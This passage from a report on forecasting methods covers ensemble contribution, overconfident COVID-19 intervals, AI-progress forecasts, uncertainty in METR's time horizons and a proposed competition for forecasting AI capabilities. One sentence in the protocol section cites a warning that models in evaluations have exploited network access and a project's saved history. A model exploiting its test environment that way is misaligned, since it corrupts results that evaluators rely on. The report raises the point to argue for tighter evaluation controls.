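| 135 | 15 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 190 | 40 | 15.8 | 11.0 |

The forecast of 190 is very useful when added to both low forecasts, but less so when added to only one of them. The first measure suits an organiser who is deciding whether to keep a model in an existing ensemble. The second measures a model's value more fairly when membership changes from week to week, but the number of groups doubles with every extra model, from about a thousand for ten models to about a billion for thirty. *modelimportance* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026) provides software for both measures that works with the data format hubs already use.

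Something similar happened in late November 2021, when nine models forecast deaths in Massachusetts for the week ending 25 December. Of the three models that Kim, Ray and Reich examine closely, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had the worst WIS, at 123.4 compared with 20.4 and 38.5. But it contributed the most to the ensemble, because it was the only one of the nine to forecast too many deaths.

Over longer periods, more accurate models mostly contribute more to the ensemble. Kim, Ray and Reich compared ten models of US deaths over 109 weeks. The two most accurate models also contributed the most, though the second most accurate contributed more than the first. A model from the University of Southern California improved the full ensemble despite an average WIS of 51.7, while the more accurate MOBS-GLEAM, at 45.8, made it slightly worse. Five of the ten models, including the hub's baseline, made the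 full ensemble worse. Only two had negative contributions when averaged over all groups of models, because a model has less to add when the other nine are already present.

These results apply to the mean, which Kim, Ray and Reich used because it is simple to analyse. With a median, the forecast of 190 in the example would contribute 2.5 points instead of 15.8. Organisers should therefore measure contribution with the formula they use to combine forecasts.

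### What rewarding contribution would change

Ranking teams by accuracy encourages them all to refine the approach that already works best. Dudley and Eisenberg argue that hubs should also publish how much each model improves the ensemble and reward teams for it. A team would then gain more from finding a new source of data than from building a slightly better version of a popular model. Submitting a near-copy of a rival's model would earn little, because the ensemble would lose almost nothing if either model were removed.

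Paying teams for their contribution to the ensemble would also discourage honest reporting. Suppose nine teams forecast 100 deaths and a tenth believes the number will be 120. If the organisers average the forecasts, the tenth team can bring the ensemble to 120 only by reporting 300. That maximises its expected contribution but badly misleads anyone who reads its forecast alone. Using the median would remove this incentive, but the team's honest forecast would then have no effect, since the ensemble would stay at 100 whether it reported 120 or 300.

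A model's contribution also depends on what everyone else submits. A team could lose its reward because a rival adopted the same good idea, and a poor model could earn a reward for a few weeks because its errors happened to offset those of the other models. Dudley and Eisenberg would require every model to beat a simple baseline, which would exclude the worst of these poor models. A hub could reduce the other problems by ranking teams on a proper score and publishing contributions separately, averaged over at least a season. Funders could then use the contributions to decide which unusual models to support, without giving teams a reason to distort their weekly forecasts.

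### How many bots make the best team?

Metaculus tested team size in its spring 2026 tournament, using 99 questions that both AI bots and professional forecasters answered. It ranked the bots on the other questions, took the best 2, 3, 4 and so on, and combined their forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. A score of zero means the bots did as well as the team of ten professionals, and a negative score means they did worse.

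The best bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, and a team of four scored highest. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around 50 bots. Metaculus warns that the differences among the smaller teams are too noisy to show which size is best. Even the gain over a single bot is uncertain. In the main comparison with the professionals, the bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

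The decline beyond ten bots seems to conflict with the hubs' results, where larger ensembles were usually at least as good, but the two tests added members differently. Becker and colleagues averaged over all possible combinations, so the members of larger groups were no weaker on average than those of smaller ones. Metaculus added bots in order of skill, so each new bot was likely to be worse than those already in the team. Also, more than a third of the 173 bots were Metaculus' own and shared a prompt. If these bots made similar mistakes, they would have pulled a large team's median in the same direction.

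The best open-source bot, nostreambot, which came 11th, takes the median of forecasts from several leading AI models. It includes Grok partly because Grok's forecasts have a low correlation with the others. Metaculus suggests testing teams of strong bots that complement each other, since choosing bots by overall rank may leave out one with a useful speciality.

### Combining estimates of AI capability

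Organisers who ask people or bots to predict an AI model's test result can combine the predictions the same way a hub does. They should expect the errors to be correlated, especially if many of the bots run on the same few language models or if those models learned from similar text. Ten bots built on one model may provide little more information than a single bot. A simple precaution is to take the median within each group of related bots before combining the medians.

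The same problem affects AI systems that grade answers. Suppose three graders are each wrong on 10% of answers. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If shared training data leads them to make all the same mistakes, the vote will still be wrong 10% of the time, and their unanimous agreement will make the wrong grades look reliable.

Estimates from several evaluators need different treatment, because errors in elicitation tend to make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose three evaluators give the same model the same tasks, and it solves 40%, 45% and 70%. The median is 45%, but if the third evaluator used better tools and the result is sound, the model can solve 70%. An organiser who wants to know what the model could do for skilled users should investigate the highest result instead of treating it as an outlier. Leakage or a lucky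 run can also produce a high result, so the evaluator should repeat the test on new tasks. The median may be a better guide to what an ordinary user would get.

Several benchmarks can share a flaw that averaging won't remove. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60%, but its training data included material close to the questions in five public tests, which raises its score on each by eight points. Each test also has an independent error of about five points. Averaging the five scores reduces the independent error to 2.2 points but leaves the eight-point increase, so the result is about 68%, with a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 72%. The estimate looks more precise than one from a single test, but its interval excludes the true value.

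Grouping similar tests helps to expose a flaw they share. If four public tests put a model at 80% and one new private test of the same skill puts it at 60%, a simple average gives 76%. Averaging the public tests first and then the two groups gives 70%. But if memorised questions caused the gap, the private figure is a better estimate than either average. Evaluators should publish the figure for each group, because a gap between them is a reason to look for the cause.

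Hubs could learn how far to trust each model because the reported deaths arrived a few weeks later. Evaluators never get a final count of an AI model's true ability, so they can't calculate each benchmark's error in the same way. They can get closer by treating a later test on new questions as the outcome and recording which earlier estimates predicted it best. Until they have many such comparisons, they have little basis for using past accuracy to give one group of tests more weight than another.

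## Overconfident intervals and how they were detected

The hub's evaluators could also check teams' stated uncertainty against the deaths reported a few weeks after each forecast. Most teams' 95% intervals contained fewer than 95% of outcomes, and the intervals for case forecasts contained so few that CDC stopped publishing those forecasts. People who forecast or measure AI progress now publish intervals too, but they have far fewer outcomes to check them against.

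### Coverage of the death forecasts

According to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, only three of the 28 models had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes, and six had 95% intervals that contained less than 60%. The table shows the three models that reached 90% and five others.

| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Relative WIS |
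|---|---|---|---|
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 91% | 70% | 0.83 |
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| Baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 46% | 3.17 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 52% | 22% | 0.75 |
| PSI-DRAFT | 34% | 15% | 1.51 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |

Outcomes fell outside UCLA-SuEIR's 95% intervals 69% of the time, about 14 times as often as they should have. If its errors followed a bell curve, the intervals would have needed to be about five times as wide to contain 95% of outcomes. The ensemble's intervals would have needed to be only about a fifth wider.

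A forecast can have good coverage and still be inaccurate. The intervals of epiforecasts-ensemble1 contained nearly as many outcomes as the baseline's, but its average error was over three times as large. USC-SI_kJalpha had the opposite problem. Although its central estimates had 28% less error than the baseline's, its 95% intervals contained barely half the outcomes, so a hospital could have planned around the central estimates but not the upper limits.

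Averages over 79 weeks also don't show how the forecasts performed in the weeks that mattered most. During North Dakota's wave in late 2020 and Florida's in summer 2021, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. During Louisiana's 2020 wave and Michigan's in spring 2021, they contained at least 95% but were very wide.

### Why CDC stopped posting case forecasts

CDC began posting the ensemble's case forecasts in August 2020 and, as results came in, checked how often reported counts fell inside the prediction intervals. By November, as the winter wave began, fewer than half of the counts reported by states and territories fell inside the 95% intervals, even for forecasts made one week ahead. Coverage fell sharply again in later surges, and CDC stopped posting the forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, most locations' counts fell outside the 95% intervals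 at every horizon.

Lopez and colleagues found that nearly all the case forecasts were overconfident. One team's 95% intervals contained only 23% of outcomes, and no team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% at any geographical scale. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% in the growth phases of three waves: winter 2020, Delta and Omicron. Only one team, LNQ-ens1, had coverage of at least 90% at the national, state and county levels, but it stopped submitting in June 2021, so its record excludes the Delta and Omicron waves.

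Ranking forecasts by average WIS, the hub's main measure, would not have revealed the overconfident intervals, because the ensemble scored better than the baseline in every phase of the epidemic. A forecast can beat a baseline and still mislead people who rely on its stated range, so CDC needed an absolute check as well as a relative one.

### What made the intervals too narrow

The hub asked teams for unconditional forecasts, which should allow for every way the epidemic might develop. But most models depended on assumptions about policy, behaviour and the virus, and some teams never stated theirs. Only seven of the 28 models in the deaths evaluation explicitly assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

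A team might build a 95% interval that has the right coverage only if no new variant arrives. If a new variant has a 10% chance of arriving and would push the count outside the interval, the true coverage is 0.9 × 95%, or about 86%. The misses also come together, because a new variant affects many states at once.

Turning points caused further misses. Lopez and colleagues classified a forecast as "increasing" if it gave at least a 75% chance of a rise. Teams made such forecasts most often for weeks when cases were peaking. During the worst periods, the ensemble and other teams often predicted the right direction but were overconfident in a slower change than occurred.

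The baseline always predicts no change, which is a poor guess when cases are rising or falling quickly. It still beat most teams in those phases, and Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider intervals.

### Scoring only the turning points

Forecasts matter most in the weeks when an epidemic changes course. The deaths evaluation warns that scoring teams only on those weeks could reward models that regularly predict extreme changes, including when none occurs.

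Suppose a surge begins in 10 weeks out of 100. Each week, one forecaster gives a 10% chance that a surge will begin, and an alarmist gives 90%. The table shows their average squared errors, where lower is better.

| Weeks scored | Forecaster who reports 10% | Alarmist who reports 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 10 surge weeks | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| All 100 weeks | 0.09 | 0.73 |

Scoring only the surges makes the alarmist look almost perfect, because it leaves out 90 false alarms. Organisers can avoid this by choosing which weeks to score using only what was known when teams submitted. For example, they could report separate scores for all weeks that followed a 20% rise in cases, whether or not the rise continued.

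The low coverage in growth phases deserves the same caution, because Lopez and colleagues identified the phases using later data. A well-calibrated forecaster's 95% intervals miss 5% of the time, and those misses will cluster in surprising weeks. But this clustering can't explain all of the shortfall. If growth phases made up 20% of weeks and contained every miss, coverage in them would still be 75%. Most teams also had low coverage over the whole period, which no choice of weeks can explain.

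### Recalibrating from past errors

A team can widen its intervals using its own record, a method called recalibration. Suppose it divides each of its last 40 outcomes by the central forecast it made for that outcome. Excluding the highest and lowest ratios, the other 38, or 95%, lie between 0.8 and 1.3. If its next central forecast is 1,000 cases, its recalibrated interval is 800 to 1,300. The interval extends further above the forecast than below it because the team has tended to forecast too low.

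The hub's baseline works on a similar principle, setting its intervals from the size of past changes. It used no epidemiology, yet its 95% intervals for deaths covered 88% of outcomes, a higher share than for 24 of the other 27 models.

Recalibration fails when the next few weeks don't resemble the past ones. Errors from a calm summer are a poor guide to how wrong a forecast may be when a new variant arrives. Including earlier waves helps, but a single correction for all weeks can then make intervals too wide in calm weeks and too narrow during growth phases.

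| Interval around the central forecast | Coverage in calm weeks | Coverage in growth weeks | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±20% | 98% | 40% | 86% |
| ±70% | 100% | 75% | 95% |

The wider interval has perfect overall coverage, but it is wider than necessary in calm weeks and still too narrow in the weeks when hospitals most need a reliable upper limit.

Lopez and colleagues suggest estimating the current phase of the epidemic and accounting for it. When cases start to rise, a team could then use its errors from earlier growth phases. But when Omicron arrived, teams had only a few past waves to learn from, even though they had thousands of past case forecasts. They had also changed their models, so some of the old errors came from methods they no longer used.

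### What twenty outcomes can reveal

Small samples also limit anyone who wants to check an interval. If a forecaster's 95% intervals are correct and there are 20 independent outcomes, the chance of exactly k misses is:

C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20 − k)

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k outcomes miss. The chances of zero, one, two and three misses add up to 98.4%, so four or more occur about 1.6% of the time. Four misses therefore give an evaluator good reason to suspect overconfidence, but fewer than four give weaker grounds for ruling it out.

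| True coverage | Chance of no misses in 20 | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 12% | 13% |
| 80% | 1% | 59% |
| 60% | Almost zero | 98% |

The test reliably detects a forecaster as overconfident as the worst hub teams. But it would miss 41% of forecasters whose true coverage is 80%, even though outcomes fall outside their intervals four times as often as the forecasters claim.

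Correlated outcomes weaken the test further. Suppose the 20 outcomes come in four groups of five, and all five in a group either hit or miss together. A well-calibrated forecaster then has a 19% chance of at least five misses, so even five would not be strong evidence of overconfidence.

Forecasts for 50 states in the same week are closer to one test than to 50. If every state always hit or missed together, a well-calibrated forecaster would still expect to miss in every state in three or four of the 73 weeks that Lopez and colleagues studied. The failure in November 2020 could therefore have been bad luck, but luck is a much harder way to explain failures in three separate waves together with low coverage overall.

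### One year of AI forecasts

This problem is severe for forecasters of AI progress because one strong new model can settle many questions at once. The AI Digest survey for 2025 is one of the few sources that include both central estimates and intervals. Its 421 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. They could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast, and Epoch AI reports how many of those intervals contained the result.

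| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |
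| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% of 111 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% of 111 |

The coverage for OSWorld may reflect an earlier result of 66.3%, which Epoch AI later corrected.

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%. By this measure, the respondents were much better calibrated than most hub teams. But the 906 intervals concern only seven outcomes, and the revenue figure alone accounts for nearly a quarter of the misses. Intervals were also optional. On each question, fewer than two-fifths of those who answered gave a valid interval, and those who did may have been the more careful forecasters.

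The table shows that a central estimate can be wrong without the interval being too narrow. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, but 70% of the intervals still reached 82%. The median revenue forecast was also too low, and many of the intervals were too narrow to include the actual figure.

A near-perfect median can also be partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median of later forecasts was around 10% above it. Combining the two groups gave an estimate within a point of the result.

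The survey's revenue question gave the companies' current annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, using an outdated figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow about 3.4 times, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure may therefore explain about two-fifths of the error. The rest came from revenue growing faster than forecast, by 4.8 times in a year.

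Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to reveal much about forecasting skill.

### Forecasts that were too slow, and one that was too fast

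Longer-range forecasts of AI progress have missed by more. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts questions about threats to humanity, some of which concerned AI tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
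|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These probabilities indicate whether each result fell inside the superforecasters' 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of a higher result. If 9.3% was the chance of a score at least as high as the one reached, that score was inside the interval. Only the Olympiad result would have fallen outside. The evidence of error is that all four results were higher than the superforecasters thought likely, but the results aren't independent because all four depended on the same advances in language models.

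The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the tournament doesn't support a general rule that forecasters underestimate technology. Across the 38 questions settled so far, individual forecasters also failed to beat a program that extended existing trends. The program had an advantage because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, but the result shows why the baselines should include a trend line.

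*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. Both forecasts were more optimistic than most from the same panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

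Todd gave intervals for five forecasts and counts three outcomes as inside them and two as misses. In both misses, the forecast was much too slow. This is weak evidence of overconfidence. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of the five about 26% of the time with 80% intervals and about 2% of the time with 95% intervals. Some of the three successes are also provisional, because they concern the end of 2026.

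Todd's title fits the panel better than it fits the AI Digest respondents. The respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, and their median for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Survey results can depend as much on who answers as on how well they reason, and these respondents weren't a typical sample, because most of them expected AI that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030 or soon after.

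*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But a scenario gives one path without a range, so this grading can show only that the path was too fast, not whether its writers were overconfident. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

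A forecaster who misses in both directions needs wider intervals, whereas one who keeps missing in the same direction should move the central estimate. COVID-19 teams forecast too low as waves rose and too high as waves fell, so shifting every forecast upwards would have made the forecasts during declines worse. AI forecasters' errors have been more one-sided, but not reliably so. According to Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey after overestimating almost every benchmark and predicting little more than half the actual revenue. Someone who had corrected for those benchmark errors by expecting less progress in 2026 would have done worse.

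### Intervals around a measured capability

Evaluators also publish intervals for what an existing model can do. The best-known are for time horizons and come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model should complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works.

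METR runs each model several times on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits this curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of three hours.

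METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. A program draws families at random, so that some appear twice and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates forms the interval.

The resulting intervals are wide. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the collection were long enough to show where these models start to fail.

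### What METR's intervals leave out

Bootstrapping measures how much the estimate depends on which tasks of this kind happened to be in the collection. It can't detect an error that affects every repetition equally. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated the size of several such errors. The table combines these estimates with figures from the January note.

| Source of error | In the interval? | Possible effect on the 50% horizon |
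|---|---|---|
| Which similar tasks were included | Yes | Often a factor of two either way |
| Shape of the fitted curve | No | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Noise in the human times | No | About 30% lower for leading models, but anything from 0% to 60% |
| Publicly available tasks | No | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 without them, little change for most models |
| Elicitation | No | Unknown, but probably higher |
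| A different kind of work | No | 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use |

METR notes that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave its estimates inside the published intervals. This is true of each change alone, but the errors can add up. If task sampling and one other independent error could each move the estimate by a factor of two at the 95% level, together they could move it by a factor of about 2.7. Several of the errors also probably push the estimate in a particular direction, so widening the interval equally on both sides wouldn't correct them.

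Contamination is hard to separate from task choice. Leaving out the public tasks, which are about 15% of the total, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on five public machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine because the model is strong at similar work elsewhere. Even so, five tasks had a large effect on the horizon estimate. *How to game the METR plot* similarly objects that people drew sweeping conclusions about AI progress from just 14 tasks in earlier results.

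METR does its elicitation before computing any statistics, by trying each model on a small set of practice tasks and choosing the software that gives it tools and manages its work. The bootstrap then resamples results from that one setup. If better tools would have doubled the model's time horizon, every bootstrap estimate would still be too low, and the interval could be narrow but exclude the correct value.

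The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its human testers fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty to the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals widened by only 14%, because random errors in many tasks partly cancel. But if METR's testers were all faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals usually differ, the errors wouldn't cancel and every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's own corrections lowered them.

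The 80% horizons are even less certain. METR found that other reasonable curves could as much as double them for recent models. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. The published figures deserve little weight, since these two analyses of the same data disagree even about the direction of the error.

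### Testing an interval without a final count

No later report will give Opus 4.6's true horizon, so nobody can calculate the coverage of METR's intervals as the hubs did with theirs. Evaluators can still test the curve used to produce the intervals by hiding some tasks, predicting the model's success on them and scoring the predictions. METR did this in March, hiding whole families of tasks so that the curve wasn't fitted to tasks similar to the hidden ones. A curve with the same slope, β, for every model predicted best.

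In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used proper scoring rules in a similar test of 26 AI systems and found a way to improve the predictions. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, but beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and METR's standard curve treats them as equal.

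Evaluators can also check their intervals by re-estimating with different tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged collection, and the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. This result is encouraging, but the test was weak because the two collections shared many tasks and all 14 models were tested on the same tasks. With entirely new tasks, even perfect 95% intervals would contain fewer than 95% of the new estimates, because each new estimate has its own error. If the old and new errors are independent and equally large, the expected share is about 83%.

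Imprecise measurement also makes forecasts of capability harder to score. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Within two months, Cotra concluded from Opus 4.6's result that the forecast was much too low. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nearly all of Cotra's range was therefore above the level at which the existing tasks could be used to distinguish a good forecast from a bad one.

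METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An interval calculated from tasks that a program can grade does not show this gap between performance on those tasks and on more open-ended work.

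The estimated rate of progress is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they grow. This no longer holds if the error changes with task length. Human times for most of the longest tasks are estimated rather than measured, and METR acknowledges that a consistent error in those estimates could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

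## A competition design for AI capability estimates

Organisers can't observe an AI model's true time horizon. They can instead ask for forecasts of a named model's score on a test that nobody has written yet, because they will be able to observe that score. The protocol proposed below combines rules from pandemic forecasting hubs with practices that some AI competitions already follow. No competition appears to run all of it.

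### Fixing the target

The organiser starts by publishing exactly what entrants must forecast. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as depending on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent software, the computing budget, the grader and the date. To cover all of these, the organiser might ask entrants to forecast the percentage of 200 new software-repair tasks that version 2.1 of model M solves at the first attempt between 15 and 30 April. The rules would also name the agent software, which gives the model its tools and manages its work, allow 2 million tokens (fragments of text) per task, and specify hidden tests to grade the results.

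These details matter because changing one can shift a score by more than the gap between two models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% with one agent program and 50.7% with another, OpenAI's Codex. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% and 52.1% with the same two programs, so changing the program also changed which model scored higher.

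The organiser also has to say what happens to broken tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A model that solved 400 tasks would score 80% out of 500 but 84% out of 477. A simple rule is to have someone who hasn't seen the model's answers decide which tasks to drop.

AI competitions already do much of this. SWE-bench has a "Bash Only" leaderboard where every model uses the same minimal agent program. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainers ran the current models themselves that month instead of relying on developers' figures. Keeping the model version fixed is harder when only the developer holds the weights. The organiser can then require the developer to confirm in writing that the version won't change, as Arena does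 for models it lists before release.

### Collecting dated forecasts

Before a common deadline, the developer and at least two outside evaluators each submit quantiles for the score, and a baseline provides another set. The organiser can give the forecasters the previous round's tasks as examples, because it won't use those tasks again.

Surveys of AI progress already collect forecasts of benchmark results. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited entries until 25 January and linked to a public leaderboard of the previous year's forecasters. But an annual survey can go out of date quickly, and a long entry period mixes forecasts made with different information. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May, that asked for the longest 80% time horizon any model would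 reach by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, which anyone answering in the last few days could have seen. A hub-style time stamp would let the organiser separate answers given after that result from earlier ones.

No competition seems to ask developers for quantile forecasts of their own models' results on a test that hasn't been written yet. Developers have test results that outsiders lack, so their forecasts could be the most informative. The forecasts would also record how well a company understands its own model.

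The simplest baseline repeats the previous model's score. Once several models have taken the same series of tests, the organiser could add a statistical baseline such as BenchPress, from *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026). BenchPress predicts a model's missing scores from its known scores and other models' results, and can give a 90% interval for each prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested it on 27 models, comparing each only with models released earlier. With five of a new model's scores revealed, the median error was 4.83 points. This somewhat understates the error, because it counts the revealed scores as perfect predictions, but the method takes little compute and would be harder to beat than the previous model's score.

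### Writing and running the test

The organiser writes the tasks after the deadline, so models can't have been trained on them and forecasters can't have seen them. The Konwinski Prize, or K Prize, already works this way. *Konwinski Prize* (Konwinski, 2024) describes adapting SWE-bench's method of collecting problems for this purpose. The first round attracted 616 teams, and *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) repeated an offer of $1 million for the first open-source system to exceed 90%.

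Many competition platforms can run entrants' code on the organiser's side, which lets the organiser enforce a computing budget. This works for models with downloadable weights. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the organiser should finish the whole test within a few days and treat the tasks as public afterwards. The organiser should also limit what the model can access during the test. In an appendix about models exploiting network access and a project's saved history, the Center for AI Safety warns that some simple agent programs give a model unrestricted command-line access.

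### Scoring, publishing and withdrawing

The organiser scores every forecast with the weighted interval score (WIS). It then publishes all entries, their median ensemble, the model's answers and the tasks. It should pay any prizes according to score instead of paying only the winner.

AI forecasting competitions have adopted parts of this step. Metaculus publishes its bots' scores and rankings, and AI Digest's 2025 survey includes central estimates and intervals, which are enough to calculate a simple weighted interval score (WIS).

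Finally, the organiser tracks how often results fall inside the ensemble's 95% intervals and announces in advance when it will stop presenting the ensemble as a reliable forecast. No AI competition seems to have such a rule. CDC withdrew its COVID-19 case forecasts only after coverage had collapsed in several waves, and a rule fixed in advance would make that decision harder to delay.

One possible rule is to withdraw the ensemble if two of its first five intervals miss. If the rounds are independent, this rule would withdraw a well-calibrated ensemble about 2% of the time, one with 80% coverage about a quarter of the time, and one with 60% coverage about two-thirds of the time. After 20 rounds, the organiser could switch to the more sensitive test of four misses in 20. The organiser should keep collecting and scoring forecasts after a withdrawal, to help decide whether to resume.

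### One round with invented numbers

Suppose the previous model scored 50% in the last round, and four forecasters predict the new model's score on 200 new tasks. The new model solves 124 of them, or 62%. The table gives each forecaster's quantiles in percentage points and the resulting WIS (lower is better).

| Forecaster | 2.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 97.5% | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 60 | 67 | 70 | 73 | 80 | 4.40 |
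| Evaluator A | 44 | 54 | 60 | 66 | 76 | 1.92 |
| Evaluator B | 40 | 50 | 56 | 60 | 74 | 3.34 |
| Baseline | 36 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 64 | 6.48 |
| Median ensemble | 42 | 52 | 58 | 63 | 75 | 2.23 |

With four entries, the median is halfway between the middle two. The middle two central estimates are 56 and 60, so the ensemble's central estimate is 58.

The developer's forecast was too optimistic, but it still improved the ensemble. Without it, the ensemble median would have been identical to Evaluator B's forecast, and its WIS would have been 3.34 instead of 2.23. The organiser should publish the ensemble both with and without the developer's forecast, since readers may reasonably distrust the version that includes it.

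If the 200 tasks are independent, the result has a standard error of 3.4 points and a 95% interval of about 55% to 69%. Forecasters have to allow for this sampling error too, because even someone who knew that the model's true success rate was 70% would need a 95% interval of about 64% to 76% for the measured score.

The same uncertainty affects the ranking of forecasters, so one round can't establish who forecasts best. If the model had solved 57% of the tasks, Evaluator B would have beaten Evaluator A, and the baseline would have beaten the developer.

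To measure progress, the organiser also runs the previous model on the new tasks, and that model solves 104 of them, or 52%. The new model solves 30 tasks that the old one fails and fails ten that the old one solves. The improvement is ten points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16. Comparing the new 62% with last round's 50% would give 12 points, but some of that gap comes from a difference between the two sets of tasks.

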